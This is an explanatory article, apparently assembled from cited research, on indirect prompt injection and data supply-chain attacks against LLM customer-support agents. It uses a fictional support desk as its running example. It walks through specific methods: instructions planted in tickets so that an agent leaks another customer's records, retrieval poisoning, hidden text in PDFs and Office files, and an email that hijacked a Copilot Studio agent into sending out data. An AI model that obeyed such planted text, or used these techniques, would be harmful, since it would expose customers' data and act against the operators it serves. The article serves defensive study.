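# Data supply-chain attacks on LLM agents through support tickets and knowledge bases

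## How AI agents use support tickets and knowledge-base articles

In a data supply-chain attack on an AI agent, an outsider writes text into a store that the agent later reads while working for someone else. The store may be a queue of support tickets, a customer form, an issue tracker or a knowledge base, which is a company's collection of help articles and internal guides for its customers and staff. The text may contain an instruction for the agent or just false information. The outsider doesn't need a staff password or direct contact with the agent.

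These attacks target LLM agents. A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text, and an LLM agent is a model that can also call tools to carry out a task, for example to read records, change them or send email. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), a bare model takes one input and produces one output, while an agent keeps state across turns, follows plans and changes its environment. Hostile text can therefore lead an agent to alter a customer's account, whereas it could only spoil a bare model's answer.

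Customer service organizations adopted these agents quickly. Salesforce, which sells them, reports that 39% of such organizations used AI agents in 2025 and 66% in 2026. Salesforce's *State of Service*, based on a survey of 3,075 service professionals, reports that AI completed 40% of the case-resolution interactions it took part in without human help. The platform run by ServiceNow, another vendor, resolves more than 100 million customer cases a month, according to Fortune (2026). Outsiders write the opening lines of many such cases.

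### A fictional support desk

Larkfield is an invented company that sells invoicing software to small businesses. Ines runs a bakery, pays for a Larkfield account and files a ticket when something breaks. Marek leads the support team. He can open every customer's records, issue refunds and send email from the company's address. An AI agent in a panel beside his ticket queue reads tickets and searches the knowledge base. An attacker has signed up for a free trial and can only file tickets, as any customer can. The attacker has no staff login and can't edit articles or see the agent's instructions.

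Larkfield's agent works with Marek's permissions when Marek asks it to do something. Real products do the same. ServiceNow's *Exploring Now Assist AI agents* describes a set-up in which the agent's tools run as the logged-in user and administrators can look up who approved which action. Because the agent has the user's permissions, it can read text written by someone with almost no access while it temporarily has nearly full access.

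### One harmless request

On Monday morning Ines reports that her invoices download as blank pages. Larkfield's ticketing software stores the report as ticket 4127. The software fills in the number, time and account, but Ines writes the description and can type whatever she likes there. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes an agent on a live support desk whose tickets have the same kind of field. Over 17 weeks the agent handled 232 tickets for an online data-reporting service. Monitoring software raised 203 of them in a fixed format. Customers wrote the other 29 and were given a template, but nothing enforced it.

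Marek asks the agent to deal with ticket 4127. The model has no connection of its own to the ticket database, so it outputs a tool call. This is a short structured piece of text that names a tool and its arguments, in this case the ticket-reading tool and the number 4127. Ordinary program code around the model runs the call and returns the ticket.

The model then outputs a second call, to the search tool, with a query about blank invoice downloads. Larkfield has already split its articles into passages and computed an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, for each one. The search program returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the query's. Searching a document store for relevant passages and adding them to the model's input is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The agent that D'Antonio and Xie built retrieved five passages at a time from its runbook,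 the engineers' manual of repair procedures, and could also look up its own replies to earlier tickets.

Everything now sits in one context, which is all the text the model receives at once: Larkfield's standing instructions, the descriptions of the tools, Marek's request, Ines's ticket and the passages from the knowledge base. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, write the growth of the context as a simple rule,

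c_k = c_(k−1) ⊕ τ_k

where c_k is the context after round k, τ_k is the turn just finished (the call and its result) and ⊕ means appending. The loop runs until the model outputs a stop. In a conventional agent nothing drops out along the way, so the model processes Ines's words again at every later step.

Marek can easily tell his company's words from a customer's, but this is harder for the model. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model processes the operator's instructions, the retrieved documents and the user's message as a single stream of tokens, and that no mechanism at run time separates trusted instructions from untrusted content. Developers can train a model to give some parts of the stream more weight than others, but the model still receives them together.

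According to one passage, an outdated browser extension causes blank downloads. The model can now write a reply to Ines or call another tool. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a test of agents on customer-record systems, separates support-desk tools that only read, such as those that fetch a customer's record or search the knowledge base, from those that write, such as one that creates a case. Some desks let the agent resolve the problem itself. In the incident workflow in ServiceNow's *Examples of using AI agents*, an agent with high confidence in its solution posts it and closes the incident. Otherwise, the agent passes its findings to a specialist.

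A system may check the model's output before it takes effect. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents, models this check as a gate that allows each proposed tool call, blocks it or holds it for human approval. Larkfield's gate lets replies go out immediately and holds refunds for Marek's approval. Ines gets her answer within a minute, which is realistic, since D'Antonio and Xie's agent posted its first comment after a median of 36 seconds.

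An agent can mishandle a support request even when nobody has interfered with it. Banerjee and colleagues ran sixteen systems through 555 tasks and counted a task as passed only if every required action, reply and final record was right. The best system passed 83.60%. Customer support was the hardest of the nine business areas, with an average pass rate of 56.35% across the systems. Some of what looks like sabotage on a support desk will therefore be ordinary error, and the same errors can make an attack fail if it needs the agent to get several steps right.

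### Opened by number or found by search

Ines's ticket and the article about browser extensions reached the context by different routes, and an attacker has to plan for each route differently.

When Marek asked for ticket 4127, the agent opened it by number and added the text to its context, regardless of what it was about or how badly it was written. This route is easy for an attacker because support desks routinely open tickets from strangers. The attacker also has some control over the timing. However, a ticket opened by number usually affects only requests about that ticket.

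An agent finds knowledge-base articles through search, so a malicious article has to rank above the other passages for a query its author never saw. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) placed ordinary malicious text in 11 standard document collections and found that natural queries never retrieved it. When they added a short fragment designed to get the text retrieved, retrieval rose to nearly 100%. A single retrieved passage can reach every user who asks a matching question, which increases the attacker's reward.

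The same text can reach an agent both as the ticket it is working on and as a search result. ServiceNow's *Investigate and resolve ITSM incidents agentic workflow* describes a workflow that starts from an incident number and then searches for knowledge articles and similar resolved incidents. With this workflow, a ticket that Marek opens by number on Monday can appear in the agent's search results on Thursday, while it is working on someone else's problem.

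The route also affects when the text arrives, and a ticket opened by number normally comes in with the first call. Wen and colleagues measured attacks on undefended agents in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks with hostile text planted in the data. In tasks that took four rounds, attacks succeeded 60.53% of the time when the hostile text arrived in the first round, 15.38% in the second, 5.88% in the third and never in the fourth. They attribute the drop to persistence, since early text gets more chances to act. Tasks in which text arrives early may also differ in other ways, so the figures do not isolate that cause.

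### Indirect prompt injection and the data supply chain

The general term for this kind of attack is indirect prompt injection. The attacker places hostile instructions in data that the system later reads while serving someone else. The term "prompt injection" is slightly older. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a history of such attacks, dates its introduction to September 2022. It originally referred to people typing hostile instructions into a system they were using themselves.

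Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection and gave the first systematic account of it in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They argued that an application that feeds retrieved text to a model blurs the line between data and instructions, so processing an untrusted document is close to running an untrusted program. Their taxonomy of possible harms included data theft, fraud and self-spreading messages, and they demonstrated examples on Bing Chat, then Microsoft's new search assistant, and on mock applications they built. One mock application could read and send email, look up an address book and keep notes between sessions, which is similar to what Larkfield's agent can do.

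The tests showed what a model may do with hostile text once it has it but, like many later tests, not whether a search would have retrieved that text. The researchers prepared the content that the mock applications received, and for Bing Chat they often put the hostile text in a page that was already open in the browser. Chang and colleagues complain that most of the research after 2023 did not address retrieval either.

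The data supply chain is the set of people, forms, imports and copying steps through which text reaches the stores that an agent reads while running. It is often longer than the people who run the support desk suppose. Zendesk, which makes help-desk software, at first let its AI agents use only a company's own help-center articles. It later added Confluence wiki pages, content crawled from websites and records imported from other systems. Each added source brings in more authors, most of whom don't know about the agent.

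An agent may also search outdated copies of outside pages. According to Zendesk's *Importing knowledge sources for an advanced AI agent*, a search of the help center covers its current content, while a search of an external source covers content from the last synchronization, usually within the past 24 hours. If the owner of an outside page removes a hostile paragraph at noon, the agent may keep finding it until the next morning. The same software follows each article's viewing permissions, so a customer who has not logged in gets answers only from public articles. These permissions control only who can read an article, regardless of who wrote it.

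Tickets can also feed the knowledge base. Ahmed and colleagues list tickets, product reviews and indexed web pages among the legitimate channels through which an outsider can add to it. D'Antonio and Xie deliberately built a version of this loop. When a ticket closed, a second agent compared the first agent's advice with the actual fix and suggested edits to the runbook, which engineers could review and adopt. This helps keep the runbook current, but it also means that text from a customer's description field can reach the document the agent consults first, with an engineer's review as the safeguard.

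### Four conditions for a successful attack

Suppose the attacker files a ticket at Larkfield that contains a planted instruction, which is text written for the agent to obey. For the attack to work, the ticketing system has to store the text, the text has to enter the context during a later request, the model has to follow it, and the agent has to be able to do what it asks. That last condition requires a suitable tool, sufficient permissions, a gate that lets the call through, and enough competence to carry it out. A planted falsehood has to meet the same four conditions, except that the model has to rely on it as true rather than follow it.

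Each condition matters only if the earlier ones hold, so the chance of success is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(success) = P(stored) × P(in context | stored) × P(followed | in context) × P(able | followed)

The vertical bar means "given that". With invented values of 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the product is 0.018, or just under 2%. Halving any one factor halves the result, and if any factor is zero, the attack fails. But an attacker can easily file many tickets. If they filed a hundred and each had an independent 1.8% chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 84%. Assuming independence probably overstates the attacker's chances, since a filter that stops one ticket is likely to stop its near-copies too.

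A published success rate may cover only part of this product. An experiment that puts hostile text straight into the context, for example, does not measure the first two factors. Exposure also does not guarantee that the model will obey. *SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) counts exposure, meaning that a planted page reached the context, separately from hijacking, meaning that the model carried out the page's instruction. It tested two small models on 104 cases in which search had already delivered the planted page and confirmed no hijacks, though four cases in each run stayed unresolved. By contrast, when Chang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on a different task, one poisoned email found through an ordinary request for a summary led a group of agents to send out secret login keys in more than 80% of trials.

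One also cannot multiply probabilities taken from different studies, because they must all be conditional on the same text. Wording that makes a search more likely to retrieve a ticket may also make the ticket easier for a filter to catch or harder for a model to follow. The next sections compare these attacks with attacks that come from the user, then cover the four conditions in turn.

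## How poisoned data differs from an attack by the user

Suppose Larkfield adds a chatbot to its help page, where customers can ask about their own accounts. The attacker asks it for the text of ticket 4127, Ines's report about her blank invoices, and the chatbot refuses. The attacker then claims to be Ines, then a Larkfield engineer. Neither claim works, because the chatbot's ticket-reading tool checks which account is logged in and returns only that account's tickets. Even if the attacker fooled the model, it could not retrieve Ines's ticket.

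The attacker then files ticket 4131, which describes a failed payment. Further down in the ticket, the attacker asks whichever agent reads it to include the contents of ticket 4127 in its reply. The next day Marek tells his agent to deal with ticket 4131. This agent's tool also checks who is logged in, but the user is now Marek, who may open any ticket in the company. If the model follows the planted request, the attacker receives what Ines wrote in the reply to ticket 4131.

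The attempt on the chatbot is a direct prompt injection, meaning the person using the system typed it, while the attempt through the ticket is indirect.

| | Attacker asks the chatbot | Attacker plants the request in a ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text | The person using the chatbot | An outsider, while Marek uses the agent |
| Who suffers the harm | Usually the company; other customers too if the chatbot can open their data | Any customer whose records Marek can open, and the company |
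| Whose permissions the agent uses | The attacker's | Marek's |
| When the attack takes effect | During the conversation | When a later request brings the text into the context |
| How many people one text can reach | Usually one conversation | One request if the agent opens it by number; everyone with a matching question if search finds it |
| What the attacker can observe and correct | Every reply, within seconds | Often only the reply to the ticket, or nothing |
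| Which logs and filters cover it | The chat log and filters on user messages | The ticket database and any log or filter that covers tool results |

The attacker gains Marek's permissions but loses most of the feedback. An attacker using the chatbot could have a program try thousands of wordings, and Ahmed and colleagues assume in their threat model that attackers do this without limit. With a ticket, the attacker doesn't know when Marek will open it or what else the context will contain. If nothing comes back, the attacker can't tell whether the model ignored the request or the gate blocked the call. A support desk still gives the attacker more feedback than a web page would, because it replies to tickets.

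Marek also can't protect himself by being careful about what he types, because a well-meaning user can set off the attack just by asking the agent to fetch something. Wen and colleagues give this as one reason indirect injection can do more harm than direct injection. They also cite the agent's powerful tools and the ease of planting text in many places at once.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority to do what a less privileged party wants. Marek's agent is one when it opens Ines's ticket for the attacker. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), applies the idea to language models and calls them "inherently confusable". Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that they can only reduce the risk in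 a language model.

Larkfield's ticket tool shows why this problem is hard to fix. The tool checks on whose behalf each call is made, but Marek started the agent that made the call for ticket 4127. The call contains a tool name and a ticket number, but no record of whether Marek's sentence or the attacker's led the model to make it.

The mismatch of authority can be written as a difference between two sets,

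M = A_agent \ A_writer

where A_agent is everything the agent may do during the request, A_writer is everything the text's author may do alone, and the backslash means "minus". For the chatbot, M is empty. For Marek's agent, M includes opening other customers' tickets, issuing refunds and sending email from the company's address.

M is empty for the chatbot only because Larkfield set it up well. Many companies connect an agent's tools to a service account, which belongs to the software and has the same access whoever is chatting. According to HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* (2026), a guide from a security-training site, the most common problem found in tests of real deployments is a service account with far more access than the feature needs. If the chatbot had used such an account, the attacker might have talked it into opening ticket 4127 without planting anything. NIST (2025), the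 US standards agency, warns that a user can extract database rows that a system gave the model only to summarize. A direct attack can therefore exploit a confused deputy too. The mismatch is harder to remove from a staff agent because staff need their permissions to do their work.

An outsider can also exploit an agent without getting it to exceed anyone's permissions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, studied personal assistants that recommend products and services. In their tests, the attacker is a provider who can write only the content attached to the one product it is selling. The provider can't read the user's data, change the agent's tools or alter the public facts about competing options.

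The provider knows its product but never sees the user's private details, which the agent has. The planted text therefore contains only general directions that work for any user. It directs the agent to keep the product in focus, connect what it knows about the user with the product's real features, and offer help with the next step, such as preparing a setup checklist. The agent then uses the user's private details to promote the product.

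Wang and colleagues ran 144 test cases in each of three agent environments, with GPT-5 as the assistant and six models in turn as the simulated user. Each case had three options, and the researchers changed only the provider's content. They counted a success when the simulated user explicitly chose the provider's product. Compared with neutral content, the planted directions raised the success rate by an average of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in the three environments, and the rate increased for all six user models. Real customers may be harder to persuade. The product always met the user's core requirements, so the tests don't show that an agent could sell people something plainly unsuitable.

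The paper distinguishes permission to publish content from authority to direct the user's agent. Larkfield's ticketing software handles only the permission to publish. No setting limits how much a customer's description may guide the agent's work. The same gap exists for imported articles. If a payment company's help pages are in Larkfield's knowledge base, a paragraph in them could steer Marek's agent toward recommending that company to customers. Marek is allowed to make every tool call the agent would use, so a permission check would not detect the problem.

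### Why filters on the user's message miss the attack

Many defenses screen what the user types. Ahmed and colleagues describe one example, NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding checks to chatbots. Its default check for prompt injection classifies the user's input and filters the model's output. In Marek's case, the input is a harmless request to deal with ticket 4131, so even a perfect input classifier would let it through. The planted text arrives afterwards, as the result of a tool call, which the input classifier doesn't check.

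Ahmed and colleagues built a defense that also ranks the sources of text when it assembles the context and checks the model's output. On three older models, it cut the overall attack success rate from 71.4% to 11.3%. The best single-layer defense left the rate 27.3 percentage points higher than that. These rates combine direct and indirect attacks, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from catching planted documents.

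Larkfield could move its filter to check each ticket on arrival, or every tool result, so that the filter at least receives the hostile text. But legitimate tickets are full of instructions too. A customer may write "ignore my last message and resend the invoice", which looks much like an attack. Wen and colleagues note that detectors can flag such harmless requests as malicious, which makes the agent less useful. The filter often can't identify an attack from the wording alone, because a request to open ticket 4127 is fine from Ines but an attack from anyone else outside the company.

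The planted request is also hard to spot in the logs. The attacker's attempts on the chatbot leave a string of refused requests under the attacker's own account. When the planted request works, the audit log shows Marek's account opening ticket 4127 during a job that Marek did start, which looks routine because support managers open tickets all day.

David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. Failed calls are worth checking because an attacker will probably need several tries. But when the attack comes from planted text, those failures will be spread across all the employees who opened the attacker's tickets. An investigator would have to group the failures by the text in the model's context, which isn't easy with a log organized by user.

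### When the sender is also the user

Whether an attack is direct or indirect depends on which system is reading the text. Suppose the chatbot refuses an attacker's request and passes the conversation to Larkfield's staff. The software saves the transcript as a ticket, and Marek asks his agent to summarize it. The attacker's sentences were a user's message to the chatbot, but they are data for Marek's agent. The chatbot's refusal didn't remove them from the transcript. If the software doesn't save a warning with the transcript, Marek's agent has to assess the text from scratch, and it has Marek's permissions.

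An agent that answers email is harder to classify. *A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025) describes an email attack by Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. Zenity attacked its own copy of a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had made with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. The copy started work whenever an email arrived, whoever had sent it, and it could look up customer records in Salesforce and send email. Zenity had already got it to reveal the names of its files and tools.

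One email with planted instructions led the agent to send an entire internal file listing customers and the staff responsible for them to an outside address. Another led it to send customer records from Salesforce. No employee clicked on or approved anything. The file held only about ten rows of data, and no real McKinsey customers were involved. The demonstration shows that this design was open to attack, but Sharbat gives no success rate.

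As in the attempt on Larkfield's chatbot, the sender wrote directly to the agent, got an answer within seconds and could try again. But this agent worked with the company's permissions, as Marek's agent does. The attacker therefore had quick feedback and broad access, while neither attempt at Larkfield offered both.

Because the email was the agent's input, an input filter could catch it. Zenity reported the problem to Microsoft on February 21, 2025, and Microsoft issued a fix on April 24 and paid Zenity $8,000. Sharbat's tests suggest that the fix is mainly a classifier that recognizes injected instructions. The original emails stopped working, but Sharbat expects other wordings to get through. Sharbat also advises companies to list the exact addresses that can start an agent, which is sensible for an internal mailbox but impractical for a public support address that has to accept mail from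 strangers.

### How OWASP, NIST and MITRE classify the attack

Three organizations publish the classifications that security teams use most. One is OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on application security and ranks the ten main risks for applications built on language models. Its list published in August (OWASP, 2026) puts injection by the user and injection through poisoned data under one entry, Prompt Injection, which ranks first. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a vendor's summary of the new edition, explains that the input can come from retrieved documents, tool output or stored memory as well as from a user.

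Prompt injection's first place in the OWASP ranking rests mainly on expert opinion. Respan reports that OWASP gave a community vote three quarters of the weight and a set of 6,639 classified incidents one quarter. By incident counts alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. The project's leaders think few clear cases reach public databases because companies defend against it so actively. That may be right, but the counts would also be low if successful attacks were rare, or if victims recorded them as data leaks without finding the cause.

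NIST separates the attacks by the attacker's position. It calls an attack a "direct prompting attack" when the attacker is the system's primary user. Direct prompt injection is the subset in which that user's instructions are appended to more trusted ones, such as the developer's. NIST calls an indirect prompt injection "agent hijacking" when the planted instructions make an agent do something harmful. Ticket 4131 closely matches that definition.

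MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. The *Direct* entry covers an adversary who injects prompts as a user of the model. The *Indirect* entry covers prompts that arrive through a separate data channel, such as text from a database or website, and the target may be an unwitting user. ATLAS also lists a "triggered" form, which user actions or system events set off. The Copilot Studio email fits this form because its arrival started the agent, but it could also count as indirect, since the categories can overlap.

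The classifications agree well on planted instructions but less well on planted falsehoods. If someone planted a false refund policy in Larkfield's knowledge base, the article would fall outside NIST's definition of agent hijacking because it contains no instruction. According to Respan, OWASP's 2026 entry on data and model poisoning covers data whenever a system takes it in, retrieves it or reuses it, so the false article would fit there. If the attacker also exploited how the search compares embeddings, OWASP's entry on vector and embedding weaknesses might apply too.

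### Poisoned training data and malicious packages

"Poisoning" more often refers to corrupting the examples from which a model learns, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. NIST describes backdoors of this kind, in which a particular word or phrase makes the trained model misbehave. Ticket 4131 does not change the weights and can affect the model only while it is in the context. Larkfield can end the attack by deleting the ticket and every copy of it, although this won't undo any damage. HackerDNA points out that a company with a poisoned model has to recheck its data, retrain the model or replace it.

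The defenses differ too. NIST suggests that providers of training data publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file, so that anyone who downloads the data can check that nobody has altered it. Ticket 4131 would pass the same check, because it is exactly what its author wrote. The same ticket can become part of both attacks if Larkfield later trains a model on its closed tickets, because the attacker's text then becomes training data.

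A malicious software package does its damage when a computer runs it. OWASP covers such packages under its supply chain entry, along with tampered models and datasets. HackerDNA describes a recent version in which attackers register, in advance, plausible package names that coding assistants sometimes invent, so a developer who accepts the suggestion installs hostile code. Scanning for known malicious code can help catch such packages. A support ticket does harm only if a model acts on its text, because it contains no code that runs by itself.

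### The comparison with SQL injection

In an SQL injection attack, someone types commands in SQL, the database query language, into an ordinary field such as a search box. If the program pastes that text into its own query, the database runs the commands. Prompt injection looks similar because there too a program combines trusted instructions with untrusted text. David C considers the comparison dangerous because SQL injection has a fix, and security staff who know that fix may expect one for prompt injection.

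Parameterized queries prevent SQL injection. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder, such as "find the ticket whose number is ?", and supplies the value separately, so the database never treats the value as part of the command. A language model has no equivalent because it predicts the next token from all the text so far. In David C's view, marking text as data, training the model and filtering only impose a distinction between instructions and data that the technology itself lacks, so some risk will always remain. A language model may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate that risk.

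This holds for the model itself, but developers can enforce some separation in the software around it. In AgentSys, a design by Wen and colleagues, a subordinate agent with its own context reads outside data. It can pass only values in a fixed format to the main agent, and ordinary code checks the format. On AgentDojo, this isolation alone cut the attack success rate to 2.19%, and further checks cut it to 0.78%. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as an undefended one. This design is much closer to a parameterized query than a warning in the prompt would be, and it is consistent with David C's advice to rely on safeguards that don't use a language model. It still doesn't guarantee protection against every input, because the subordinate agent has to read the hostile text and a value in the right format can still be wrong.

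The comparison also fails because a support agent needs to act on requests in tickets, while a database never needs to carry out what someone types into a search box. Ines wants her invoices fixed, and helping her means doing some of what she asks. Larkfield therefore has to set permissions for which requests each customer may make. Even perfect separation of instructions from data wouldn't stop a false refund policy, because the policy is itself data and the agent would still rely on it. Parameterized queries have the same limitation, since they don't check whether the data they store is true.

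David C fears a repeat of the history of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. The incident counts behind OWASP's list don't yet show such a wave for prompt injection. To limit the damage, David C passes on a simple rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. For a context with several authors, this amounts to

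A_allowed = A_user ∩ A_1 ∩ … ∩ A_n

where A_1 to A_n are the permissions of the authors and ∩ means that only what all the sets share remains. Once Marek's agent has read ticket 4131, it can do only what the attacker could do, and the call for ticket 4127 fails just as it did on the chatbot.

The rule also stops the agent from issuing a refund that an honest customer is owed, so Marek has to do it himself. Nor does it protect anything the agent has already read. If Marek had been working on Ines's ticket in the same session, her words would already be in the context, and the agent could copy them into its reply without another call to the ticket database.

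## How hostile text enters tickets, forms and knowledge bases

Marek's agent can read an attacker's text only after Larkfield has stored it. How hard it is for the attacker to get text stored depends on who may write to each store and whether anyone reviews the text first.

| Way in | What the attacker needs | Who sees the text before an agent can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Web form | An email address, sometimes only a name | Usually nobody |
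| Email to the support address | A mail account | Usually nobody |
| Public issue tracker | A free account | Nobody, though other users may notice it later |
| Reply or attachment on a ticket | A customer account, or a place on the ticket's copy list | Usually nobody |
| Partner's web page or shared document | Control of the page, or editing rights | An employee, when first connecting the source |
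| Internal wiki | An employee's login | Nobody, unless the company requires approval |
| Help article | An editor's login, or an editor who copies from a ticket | A second editor, if the company requires review |

### Tickets that strangers can open

The attacker at Larkfield signed up for a free trial, but many support desks don't require even that. Zendesk lets a company accept tickets from anyone, registered or not. A program can also submit anonymous requests, and according to Zendesk's *Creating and managing requests*, the only detail the program must give about the sender is a name, which the sender can invent.

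In October 2025 someone used this openness to flood a journalist's inbox with thousands of messages within a few hours (KrebsOnSecurity, 2025). The sender had opened tickets with the journalist's address at hundreds of companies, and each help desk mailed a confirmation. In March 2026 Zendesk began to hold anonymous web requests until the sender clicks a link in a verification email or an employee releases the ticket. The check doesn't cover requests that arrive by email or messaging, and a company can turn it off (Zendesk, 2026). Automatic rules don't run on a ticket while it is on hold, so an agent that starts through such a rule shouldn't receive the ticket during that time. Once the sender clicks the link, the ticket goes through with every field and attachment intact. The check proves only that the sender controls an email address, which an attacker can get for free.

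Email is just as open. Atlassian's *What are customer permission settings for email requests?* explains that when a Jira service desk accepts mail from anyone, a person who writes in automatically becomes a customer. During 2026 Zendesk made sender authentication compulsory for incoming mail, but this checks whether a message comes from the domain in its address, so an attacker who writes from their own domain can pass.

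Ordinary security filters do little to stop hostile tickets. Park points out in *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, part of a series from the security company Trend Micro, that a web firewall looks for code and malformed data, while a hostile ticket is plain prose. Researchers have attacked agents from Salesforce and Microsoft by submitting such text through public forms.

Larkfield could make everyone log in, which Zendesk calls the strongest protection against unwanted anonymous requests. But customers who can't log in need support, and people asking about prices don't have accounts yet. After Zendesk announced its verification email, Tommy12 (2026), in *Verification for anonymous help center requests*, asked for a way to turn it off so that customers wouldn't get an extra message. Another user replied that their staff fill in the form on customers' behalf. When a desk is closed to strangers, Zendesk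 still keeps their requests in a list of suspended tickets, from which an employee can recover them. Requiring a login also wouldn't have stopped the attacker with the free trial.

### Customers, partners and employees

A ticket can gain new authors after someone opens it. Depending on the settings, a customer of an Atlassian service desk can add other people by copying them into an email. Ines's ticket might contain a paragraph from someone Larkfield has never dealt with. If the agent judges the whole thread by the name of the person who opened it, it will attribute that paragraph to Ines.

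When Larkfield imports a partner's website, an employee approves the source once. The software then copies new and changed pages at every sync, and nobody at Larkfield has to look at them. An attacker who can't get into Larkfield's systems may find it easier to break into the partner's.

Many employees can usually edit internal articles. According to GitLab's *Creating and updating a knowledge article*, all of its support engineers should be able to create and update articles, including directly from a ticket. Wide editing rights help keep articles current, but they also let an attacker plant text with any one engineer's stolen login. Zendesk's Confluence import copies whole spaces, which are sections of a wiki, so an attacker can also plant text with a login that can edit even one page in a connected space.

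Importing content can also let more people read it. According to Zendesk's *Managing external knowledge connections*, an administrator has to make imported content visible to everyone before AI agents can use it. This may let an attacker check from outside whether a planted paragraph was imported.

### The import, step by step

Suppose Larkfield's wiki has a page about failed payments, labelled "unverified". One paragraph quotes a customer's explanation of the problem, after the sentence "A customer told us this and we haven't checked it." AWS's *Turning data into a knowledge base* describes how Amazon's cloud service would make such a page searchable. Other products follow much the same steps, and information about the author can disappear at most of those steps.

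1. **Fetch.** The import program connects to the wiki and downloads the page. If Larkfield uses Zendesk's import, the "unverified" label stays behind, because Zendesk's *Connecting Confluence as an external knowledge source* notes that it doesn't copy labels.
2. **Extract the text.** Another program turns the page into text and may drop the formatting that set the quotation apart. When Intercom, another help-desk vendor, imports a website, its software removes headers and footers by default. A footer warning that visitors wrote the page would go with them.
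3. **Split.** The program cuts the text into passages. The warning about the customer may fall at the end of one passage and the quotation at the start of the next.
4. **Embed.** A model computes an embedding for each passage. The embedding doesn't record who wrote the passage.
5. **Index.** The program stores the embedding in a search index. AWS also stores the passage's text and some details of the source file.

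AWS keeps a link from each passage to its document, according to AWS's *How content chunking works for knowledge bases*, so Larkfield can trace the quotation to the wiki page but not to the customer. Microsoft's *Tutorial* on designing such an index treats a passage's origin mainly as information the model needs for citations, and puts more weight on relevance to the user's question. That is reasonable for a library of trusted documents, but on Larkfield's support desk the customer's guess now looks like company advice.

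### Text that a reviewer can't see

An attacker has little reason to hide text in a ticket, since nobody has to read the ticket before the agent does. Hidden text is useful when a person reviews the document first. The threat model of Ahmed and colleagues includes a document that arrives through a legitimate channel and carries instructions its human reviewers can't see.

Browsers don't display comments in a web page's source code, but *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark of hidden instructions, notes that the comments can remain in the raw text a model receives. Some characters also take up no visible space. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) used them to mark texts and could recover the full mark after copying and pasting from online posts. An employee who pastes a customer's paragraph into an article may therefore paste invisible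 characters with it. PDFs preserved at most 20 of the 130 characters the paper tested.

Office files have many more places to hide text. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) tested ten widely used programs that extract text from Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. At least one program extracted each of 19 kinds of content that a reader doesn't see in the normal view, including hidden slides and spreadsheet rows. Another 12 kinds were visible, but each was left out by at least one program. Several programs skipped the headers of Word documents, where a company might well put a notice such as "Draft, not approved".

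An attacker can also mislead a model without hiding any text. A spreadsheet cell can store 1,000,000 but show $1,000, because Excel can display figures in thousands. Six of the seven spreadsheet programs returned the stored number. In October 2026 Li gave files with this mismatch to four chat assistants and four coding agents. All the assistants and three of the agents reported the wrong figure in at least nine of ten trials, with no warning. A false claim in hidden text worked every time on five of the eight systems and never worked on two others.

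PDFs allow similar mismatches. A PDF stores the shapes on the page separately from the letters that a program should report for them, which helps people search and copy text in unusual fonts. The page can therefore show one word while the extractor returns another. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) collected 25 mismatches of various kinds and tested them on 16 PDF programs. Each mismatch worked on at least one program. Adobe Acrobat did best, but it returned misleading text for nine of them.

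Liu and Ming then sent PDFs to seven commercial model services in March 2026. Depending on the service, between 12 and 21 of the mismatches changed the answer at least once in ten tries, and most of those did so in at least eight. Files without the mismatch never produced the false answer in 1,260 runs. The result depended mainly on the software that prepared the file, so a newer model won't necessarily solve the problem. Both studies planted false statements rather than instructions, so they show that such text reaches models and often ends up in their answers, but not how often a model would follow a hidden command.

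Developers can clean documents during import. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark of attacks through web content, includes one step that removes hidden and off-screen elements and another that strips invisible characters and replaces look-alike characters with standard ones. But cleaning only removes the hidden content that the software recognizes. Liu and Ming tested one extraction program with built-in filters for hidden content, and 11 of their 25 mismatches still got through. Larkfield also can't simply reject every file with hidden content. In Li's sample of real files, 7% of Word documents contained hidden text and 71% of presentations had speaker notes.

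Li's alternative, Prism, gives the model only the text a reader would see. In simple cases it identifies that text from the file itself, in about half a millisecond per document, and it renders the other documents. A company could instead have a model read images of the pages, but Li estimates that this costs roughly a hundred times as much as extracting text. Liu and Ming also found a web product that lost its protection on longer PDFs, apparently because it switched from images to extracted text. None of these methods removes hostile text that readers can see.

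### How copying makes a customer's words look official

Suppose the attacker mentions in a ticket that Larkfield refunds failed payments without approval, which is false. A new employee solves the payment problem, finds the ticket useful and pastes most of it into an internal article. The article shows the employee's name and is stored with Larkfield's real policies. The next time Marek's agent searches for refund rules, it may find the attacker's claim with no sign that it came from a customer.

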